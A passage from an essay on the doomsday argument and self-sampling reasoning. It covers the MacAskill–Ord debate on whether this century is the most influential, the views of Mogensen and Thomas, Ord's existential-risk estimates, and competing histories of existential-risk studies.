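| Laplace's rule, counting lifetimes | 1 in 20 | 2.1 | 84% |

Ord claimed only that the evidence could easily raise his prior above 10%. The comparison also makes his case look stronger than it is, because the priors are for different claims. MacAskill pointed out that Ord was estimating the chance of a decisive event this century, which people might be powerless to affect. Ord answered that if humanity ended in the next century, it would hardly be surprising for that century or this one to be the most influential.

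MacAskill also showed that the probabilities from Laplace's rule can add up to the wrong total. Suppose there will only ever be three people. The rule gives the first person a 1/2 probability of being the most influential, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1 because one of the three must be the most influential. Ord agreed that the rule does not suit a superlative when the total population is known. He also admitted that the rule gives humanity only a one in 2,001 chance of getting this far without a decisive event, which "reflects poorly on the prior".

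Equal chances also fit history badly. Another commenter noted that they would have made it extremely unlikely for life to reach the Moon within humanity's first million years. MacAskill was sympathetic to giving early people more weight, though not nearly as much as Ord did. If early people get more weight, the prior need not be anywhere near one in a million, and the specific arguments about AI and other dangers matter much more.

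### How extinction shortens the list

MacAskill's prior of 1/n also depends on how long humanity lasts. If it dies out this century, there will have been about 2,000 centuries instead of a million, so this one is about 500 times more likely to be the most influential. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance of extinction this century and a 95% chance that humanity lasts for a million centuries. If you then become convinced that this century is the most influential of all, the odds of extinction rise from 1:19 to 500:19, or about 96%.

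This argument is the doomsday calculation with influence in place of birth rank. MacAskill avoids the doomsday conclusion by doubting that people today are so influential. He also denies that the argument is merely a version of the doomsday argument. He accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA), which cancels the doomsday shift but does not make any particular person in a long history more likely to be one of the influential people.

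SIA cannot remove the coincidence of living so early. If 100 trillion people are still to come, everybody alive today is among the first 0.1% or so of humanity. Anyone who believes in that future already accepts that they were born remarkably early, and unusual influence is much less surprising for someone born near the beginning. A commenter on the post thought there were only three explanations for why people today seem both early and influential. They might be extraordinarily lucky. They might not be early, because the future is short or because they live in a simulation. Or early people might have less influence than they appear to. MacAskill chose the third explanation, while a doomsayer would choose a short future.

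MacAskill had himself raised the possibility that we live in a simulation, since future historians would probably want to simulate the most important period in their past, but he was reluctant to put much weight on it. Another commenter replied that simulations need not change what people should do. If the real inhabitants of the period could affect 10⁶⁰ future people, and there were only 10⁵⁰ simulations of them, nearly all the effects of their choices would still come from the real inhabitants.

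Ord noted that his prior resembles the one produced by Richard Gott's version of the doomsday argument. By Gott's reasoning, there is a 10% chance that the people born so far are among the first 10% of humanity, a 1% chance that they are among the first 1%, and so on. The chance that the total number of people ever born will be more than k times the number born so far is therefore 1/k.

Ord had wondered whether this makes the expected future small, but found that it makes it large. There is a 9% chance that the total number of births will be between 10 and 100 times the number so far, and a 0.9% chance that it will be between 100 and 1,000 times. Each range is a tenth as likely as the one before but contains totals ten times as large, so each adds the same amount to the expected total, about 230 billion people if there have been 100 billion births so far. The ranges go on for ever, so the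 expected total is infinite, even though humanity will probably end fairly soon.

He warned that this result might be fragile. If the total could not exceed 10¹⁰⁰ people, for example, the expected total would be only about 20 trillion. Even so, someone who accepts Gott's argument could still think preventing extinction is extremely valuable, because a small chance of an enormous future can outweigh the likelihood of a short one.

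### Mogensen's argument from importance

In *Doomsday rings twice*, which appeared the same month as MacAskill's post, Mogensen asks what follows if people really are as important as they seem. He defines a person's importance as the largest expected difference, for better or worse, that any action open to them could make to the value of human history. By this definition, someone who could have helped prevent extinction but did nothing is still important.

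In his example, 100 billion people ever live if humanity does not survive its present dangers, and 100 trillion if it does. In either case, 10 billion people live during the dangerous period, and nobody else is as important. They are 10% of all people in the short history but only 0.01% in the long one. Under SSA, finding that you are one of them favours the short history by 1,000 to 1, which raises a 5% probability of early extinction to 98%.

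Mogensen rejects the original doomsday argument and thinks his own argument avoids its mistake. He starts with SIA, which favours the long history by 1,000 to 1. But you also know that you are here now, and your particular place and time has exactly one occupant in either history. Under SSA, the chance of being that occupant is one in 100 billion in the short history and one in 100 trillion in the long one, which cancels the long history's advantage under SIA.

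Mogensen argues that your birth rank then adds nothing. If your place has an occupant in both histories, you must have been born before anyone who exists only in the long one, which is all the doomsday argument used your birth rank to show. Similarly, if you know that a witness described a mugger in a blue jumper, you learn nothing from hearing that the witness described either a blue jumper or a green elephant. But knowing that you are "here now" doesn't tell you that you are important, so Mogensen concludes that your importance is new evidence, and that SIA cannot cancel it without being counted twice.

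This is hard to accept given his own numbers. By this stage you know that you are among the first 100 billion people, and the same ten billion of them are important in both histories. Your chance of being important is therefore one in ten either way, so discovering that you are should not change the odds between the two histories. Someone who accepts SSA but not SIA does get 98%, but their birth rank alone would have given them the same result.

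Mogensen thought that even if the inference is valid, people could reject its conclusion by giving up the belief that they are important. Saying that every century is equally dangerous would not help. If the risk were always 15% a century, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of lasting another 3,000 years, so the future would be short anyway. People would have to believe that they could hardly affect the danger, like "a herd of triceratops glimpsing the Chicxulub asteroid". Mogensen leaned towards this view, but was unsure whether reducing extinction risk should then stop being a priority.

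It would be odd to become convinced of this by self-sampling alone, because people can investigate directly whether arms control makes nuclear war less likely, or whether better monitoring would stop an engineered disease. If the answer is yes, a low prior for being important is a weak reason to ignore that evidence. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticised both of MacAskill's arguments and found unresolved ambiguities in his definition of influence.

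### Thomas on known chances

Teruji Thomas, who later rejected the anthropic shadow, thinks learning your birth rank should not change your confidence in extinction if you already know its chance. In *Doomsday and objective chance*, Thomas (2021) imagines an even chance that humanity will end after 100 billion people or after 100 quadrillion. You then learn that you are the 70 billionth person. Under SSA, this is a million times more probable if the total is the smaller one, so a doomsayer would become almost certain of an early end. Thomas argues that you should still be 50% confident of it.

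Thomas relies on a version of the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that people should usually match their confidence to the chances they know. He applies it to people who know who they are and when they live, as people usually do. It follows that before you learned your birth rank, you should have been a million times more confident in the larger total. He admits that this sounds ridiculous, but replies that knowing nothing about your own place in the world is a ridiculous situation too.

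The Sleeping Beauty puzzle has the same structure. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Thomas argues that when she wakes, she should be one-third confident of heads, because the coin landed heads in only one of three equally likely possibilities. If she then learns that it is Monday, her confidence in heads should rise to one half. The extra waking on Tuesday corresponds to the extra people in the longer history.

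These results match SIA's, but Thomas does not have to treat existence as evidence. He also does not need to assume that the future is physically undetermined, which Leslie did assume when he weakened the doomsday argument. Given an ordinary description of the set-up, a coin toss can have a 50% chance of heads even if the exact position of every particle determines the result.

Nobody knows the objective chance of human extinction, though, so the principle does not apply directly to real forecasts. Thomas suggests that when people call something likely, they usually assume they know where and when they are. If a 5% estimate already includes that knowledge, birth rank is no reason to change it. A doomsayer would have to say that 5% is the right estimate for somebody with no idea when they live, and it is hard to see how anyone could know whether it is.

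The theory has an uncomfortable consequence if the longer history consists of a million distant copies of the shorter one. People could not tell which copy they were in, and Thomas accepts that they should then be extremely confident in the longer history, even if the two histories were known to have equal chances. Anyone who finds the presumptuous philosopher's similar conclusion absurd will probably object to this one too.

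### The estimates in The Precipice

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the probability of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. MacAskill notes that almost two-thirds of this risk comes from misaligned superintelligence, which Ord puts at one in ten. These are Ord's personal estimates for particular dangers, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude".

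Ord considered the natural risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions separately, according to the University of Oxford's *We're all playing Russian roulette*. He also considered humanity's long record of survival, as he had with Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall. He told AlterNet in *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) that this record made a natural risk of even 1% a century implausible, and his own estimate was one in 10,000.

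There is no comparable record for AI, so Ord's one in ten depends on judgements about the technology. Applying the full factor of 1,000 from the simple doomsday calculation would raise his overall estimate from one in six to 99.5%. MacAskill's prior favours a lower estimate, since it is a reason to distrust arguments that make this century look decisive. The same assumption about random sampling can therefore make Ord's estimate look far too low if one doubts that humanity has a long future, or far too high if one doubts that people today can influence that future. Thomas's approach gives a reason to leave the estimate at one in six, because Ord already knew when he lived when he made it.

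Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and found that higher estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for preventing extinction. If the risk is one in six in every century, humanity can expect to survive for five more centuries, and eliminating this century's risk entirely would add just one. Preventing a catastrophe now could secure millions of centuries only if the risk later fell to almost nothing and stayed there. Longtermists who give existential risk priority because of the vast future at stake therefore need this to be an unusually dangerous time, and a high estimate for this century alone does not show that it is.

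## What histories of the field credit with founding it

The longtermists who argued in 2019 about this century's importance belonged to a young field, existential-risk studies, whose historians disagree about when it began. Their starting points range from ancient Greece to 2002, partly because some trace an idea, others a group of worried scientists, and others an academic subject.

### Competing dates

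Beard and Torres give two reasons for dating the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Bostrom considered together the disasters that earlier writers had tended to study separately. He also widened their concern with extinction and collapse to include anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its potential.

The first reason is weak because Leslie had surveyed the whole range of dangers six years earlier. Beard and Torres themselves credit the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov with the first book-length survey, *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), so Routledge's claim that Leslie's was the first comprehensive one also looks doubtful. The second reason is better, since the idea of existential risk, including lost potential, was Bostrom's.

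This account names Leslie and the cosmologist Martin Rees, in half a sentence, as the most notable other contributors, and an endnote cites one book by each. It later credits Leslie more specifically with having treated philosophies as dangers. Neither credit depends on the argument from birth rank. Beard and Torres think the field lost Leslie's interest in people's motives after 2002 and recovered it only when Torres began writing about who might want to destroy the world.

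Beard and Bronson place the "true foundation" of the subject much earlier, with scientists and philosophers working during and just after the Second World War. SJ Beard co-wrote both histories, and they are compatible if people began studying threats to human survival in the 1940s and built an academic field around them sixty years later. But the choice of founders is an interpretation, and Rachel Bronson was then running the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which some of those scientists had started.

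Other historians trace the idea of extinction. Torres (2024), in *Human Extinction*, begins with the Presocratic philosophers. Torres gives a shorter version of this history in Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), which describes four ruptures, none of them Carter's argument. The first came in the nineteenth century, when Christianity lost its hold on educated people just as physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics, which implied that the Sun would burn out. The second was the hydrogen bomb, and the third was the evidence that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. The fourth is the recent fear that this century will be more dangerous than the previous one.

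Thomas Moynihan begins his history in the Enlightenment. He wrote a doctoral thesis, *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (2019), and then a book, *X-Risk* (2020). *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, summarises the book's story at length. Moynihan argues that before the eighteenth century, most Western thinkers assumed that nothing of value could disappear from the universe for good. Immanuel Kant was still ready to bet everything he owned that at least one other planet in the solar system was inhabited. People could grasp what extinction would mean only after they accepted that fossils were the remains of vanished species and that the rest of the universe might be empty.

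Moynihan also gives a large role to Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 essay showed how to reason numerically about events without repeated trials. The doomsday argument applies Bayes' theorem, but so do most estimates of unprecedented risks. The podcast's summary includes the argument only as a timeline entry dated 1973, and it doesn't mention Leslie. The date is probably a mistake, since Carter lectured on the anthropic principle that year but did not think of the doomsday argument until the early 1980s.

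The doomsday argument is most prominent in *Elites Against Extinction*, an essay in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. The essay opens with Bostrom's 1999 article in *Mind*, says he argued that it was reasonable to predict when the last human would be born, and then turns to the research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge. This misreads the article, in which Bostrom rebutted five objections to the argument without endorsing it. Beard and Torres also quote the article's title, "The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking", as something Bostrom argued.

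| Account | Starting point | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Beard and Torres | Bostrom's 2002 paper | Well over a hundred endnotes, some recollection, and their own division of the field into "waves" |
| Beard and Bronson | The 1940s | Cited letters, reports and treaties, and a judgement about who counts as a founder |
| Salon | The 1850s, for permanent extinction | Torres's interpretation of Western thought, with quotations but no references |
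| Hear This Idea | The Enlightenment | Moynihan's interpretation of quoted historical texts |
| Los Angeles Review of Books | Bostrom's 1999 article | The essayist's interpretation |

### Was the argument "widely accepted"?

Beard and Torres describe the field's first wave as transhumanist and utilitarian, and they list anthropic reasoning among its methods. They explain the doomsday argument by saying that people are more likely to be near the middle of human history than at either end. This is a common mistake, because the self-sampling assumption makes every position in a given history equally likely.

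After describing the doomsday and simulation arguments, Beard and Torres write that "these arguments" are "widely accepted" within existential-risk studies but generally meet with scepticism outside it. They give no citation, and for the doomsday argument the claim is hard to reconcile with what the field's leading authors wrote. Leslie accepted a weakened version of the argument. Bostrom called applying it a mistake in the paper that Beard and Torres treat as the beginning of the field. Hanson, Thomas and Mogensen rejected it, and Mogensen calls it "infamous". MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption, which cancels the argument.

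Outsiders were also divided. Greenberg attacked the argument in the London Review of Books, but most of the supporters Leslie named to Bostrom were philosophers and physicists who did not work on existential risk, such as J.J.C. Smart, Werner Israel and Frank Tipler. Beard and Torres may have been thinking mainly of the simulation argument, or may have meant only that people in the field take anthropic arguments seriously, and either claim would be easier to defend.

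Their account of the second wave, which grew out of effective altruism, is better supported. They think its Bayesian culture encouraged researchers to use evidence, "even very limited evidence", over "more purely rationalist considerations such as the doomsday ...". Researchers did rely on surveys of experts, simple models of how a disaster might unfold, and personal estimates like Ord's. But the account overstates the contrast, because the doomsday argument itself starts from a prior based on ordinary evidence, and MacAskill, Ord and Mogensen were all still arguing about self-sampling in 2019.

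### Martin Rees and the Cambridge centre

Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. He recalled in the New Statesman (2014) that he had put a question mark in the title, but that his publisher removed it and the American publishers changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. Rupke's *Doomsday discourse* treats the book as a sign that warnings of doom now come from mainstream science as well as from popular and pseudo-scientific writers.

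Rees devotes his tenth chapter, "The Doomsday Philosophers", to Carter's argument. The blog post *If We're Doomed, it's not from First Principles* (2004) quotes much of the chapter. Rees assumes that about 60 billion people have been born, and compares a history of 100 billion people with one of trillions. His version of the urn analogy has ten tickets in one urn and 1,000 in the other, which gives a factor of 100.

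He did not find this convincing. He wrote that when he first heard the argument, it reminded him of George Orwell's remark that only a real intellectual could believe such a thing. But he couldn't say exactly what was wrong with it, and warned that finding the flaw was "not a trivial exercise".

The blogger thought Rees had changed the subject by counting people instead of years. Humans have existed for tens of thousands of years, so if the present is a typical time in their history, they should last for tens of thousands more. Counting births gives a much shorter future. At 150 million births a year, the 40 billion still to come in Rees's smaller total would take only about 270 years. A doomsayer can answer that the sample is a person, and a random person is more likely to live in a crowded century than a sparsely populated one. But this answer relies on the self-sampling assumption, so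 it won't persuade anyone who doubts that people are random samples.

Rees's best-known claim is that the odds are "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation" will survive the century (quoted in Tickell, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*). He did not base this estimate on the doomsday argument. It appears early in the book, as New York Press' *Smile!* (2003) notes, well before the chapter on Carter. If it included a factor of 100, like the one in his urn example, his starting risk would have been about 1%. That is implausibly low for someone so worried about bioterrorism, who noted that a Japanese cult had tried to obtain the Ebola virus in the 1990s. Applying the same factor to a starting risk of 50% would have given him 99%.

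The estimate is about whether civilisation will survive, though people often report it as the chance of human survival, as the blogger did. If civilisation collapsed but many people survived, trillions more might still be born. Beard and Torres consider the 50% figure to have "little scientific or academic value", but they credit it with attracting public and scholarly attention.

In 2012 Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Beard and Torres say effective altruists helped found it, while the Los Angeles Review of Books essay says Bostrom's work helped inspire it. Rees had been warning about these dangers for years, and judging by his remarks about Carter's argument, it probably did not motivate him.

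Some of the centre's later research moved even further from arguments like Carter's, to questions that birth rank doesn't help answer. In 2018 Rees and five colleagues proposed classifying a global catastrophe by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people do not prevent or contain it. For example, dust from a volcanic eruption might travel through the air and destroy harvests everywhere when nobody has stored enough food.

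Beard and Torres count this research as part of a third wave, to which they say they belong. Beard works at the Cambridge centre, and Torres was a visiting scholar there in 2019. Rees endorsed Torres's book and co-edited the volume that contains Beard and Bronson's history. The division into waves is therefore an interpretation by closely connected participants, though that doesn't make the histories wrong. Authors outside these histories also treat Rees as a founder of sorts. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the risks, cites him on the dangers of new technology and Bostrom on the definition of existential risk.

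### The nuclear scientists

The case for a nuclear origin is that scientists were studying human extinction, and organising to prevent it, long before Carter thought of the doomsday argument. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, launched the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The magazine introduced its Doomsday Clock two years later.

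At first, most people expected atomic war to destroy cities but not the species. Salon attributes the change in this view to Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen-bomb test in the Marshall Islands in 1954. The explosion was 2.5 times as large as expected, and monitors detected its fallout as far away as India and Australia. The following year Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Their manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could meet. Beard and Bronson credit the conferences with vital background work for the treaties on nuclear tests, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons.

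Scientists later found another way nuclear war might kill everybody. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs threw up enough dust to block sunlight. Partly inspired by this, Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a model in 1983 in which soot from burning cities also blocked sunlight, causing a "nuclear winter". Beard and Torres see such chains of causes, from war to fire to soot to famine, as the pattern for the etiological approach, which Leslie and Bostrom then applied to many more dangers.

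This claim is strong on method, where the documents support it, but weaker as an account of the field's scope. Most of the scientists were trying to control a weapon that already existed, and had no general theory of what could end humanity or permanently limit its future. Beard and Torres add that the scientists often opposed preparing for disaster, for instance through civil defence, because they feared it would make people less careful about preventing one.

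### The transhumanists

Transhumanism better explains the field's scope. Bostrom's 2002 paper defines three of its four kinds of existential disaster by whether a posthuman civilisation arises and what becomes of it, so the classification makes little sense without transhumanist hopes. Transhumanists also had a reason to think about machines nobody had built yet, because they expected artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering to transform human life. Beard and Torres argue that transhumanists gradually came to see the dangers of these technologies by studying their benefits. In an interview with Sirius in *TESCREALism*, Torres similarly connects Bostrom's definition with the transition to a posthuman civilisation.

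The interviewer, R.U. Sirius, edited the transhumanist magazine *h+* from 2007 to 2010 and remembered the movement differently. Sirius recalled that people mostly talked about longer lives and other enhancements, and that the idea of sacrificing people now for imaginary future people did not seem to be in circulation. This is one editor's recollection, but it suggests that wanting to become posthuman did not by itself lead people to study extinction. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism with later movements such as effective altruism, but Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether this grouping explains much.

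Leslie's work doesn't fit easily with the transhumanist account. By 1996 he had listed most of the dangers Bostrom later listed, and he regarded the replacement of humans by computers as a possible catastrophe. Transhumanism probably explains why Bostrom defined existential risk as he did and put nanotechnology first, but people had other reasons to care whether humanity survived.

### The size of the future

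One of those reasons was moral. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in the nineteenth century that, from a utilitarian point of view, ending the human race would be the greatest conceivable crime. Hear This Idea presents this as a remark about failing to prevent extinction, but Beard and Torres point out that Sidgwick was discussing a universal refusal to have children. Nuclear weapons made the issue urgent. In a 1982 passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, the journalist Jonathan Schell wrote that if humanity destroyed itself, it would be "a death in the cradle".

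Two years later, in *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. His reason was that survivors could eventually rebuild, and civilisation had existed for only a few thousand years on a planet that might remain habitable for a billion more.

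Others tried to quantify the loss. Sagan calculated in 1983 that 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could hold 10²³ people if it has 10¹³ stars and each can support 10¹⁰ people. He estimated that simulated minds would make 10³⁸ lives per century possible.

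Bostrom first concluded that every delay in colonising space causes an enormous loss. But a delay of 10 million years would lose only a small part of a future that could last for billions of years, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He therefore argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

This argument explains, better than the nuclear or transhumanist accounts, why anyone would treat extinction as a separate subject and not just as the largest possible disaster. It also applies when the risk is small. Its weakness is that many people do not think the absence of future people is a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that utilitarians want people to be happy but are "neutral about making happy people". More recently, Karin Kuhlemann, a third-wave author, has argued that the harm a catastrophe does to people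 alive at the time is reason enough to study it.

The moral argument did not depend on the doomsday argument, since Schell, Sagan and Parfit had all published their versions before Leslie published Carter's idea in 1989. The two arguments also have opposing effects, because the moral argument gives more weight to a future with more people, while the doomsday argument makes that future proportionally less probable.

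In the simple calculation, "long" has 200 trillion people and a prior of 95%, so it contributes 190 trillion people to the expected total. The doomsday argument cuts its probability to just under 2%, which reduces its contribution to about 3.7 trillion. If "long" had 1,000 times as many people, it would contribute 1,000 times as much before this shift, but still only about 3.8 trillion after it. That many lives would be an excellent reason to prevent extinction, and Leslie made both the doomsday argument and the argument for preventing extinction in the same book. But the vast numbers in "Astronomical Waste" would have added almost nothing to the case for preventing extinction if Bostrom had applied the doomsday argument at full strength.
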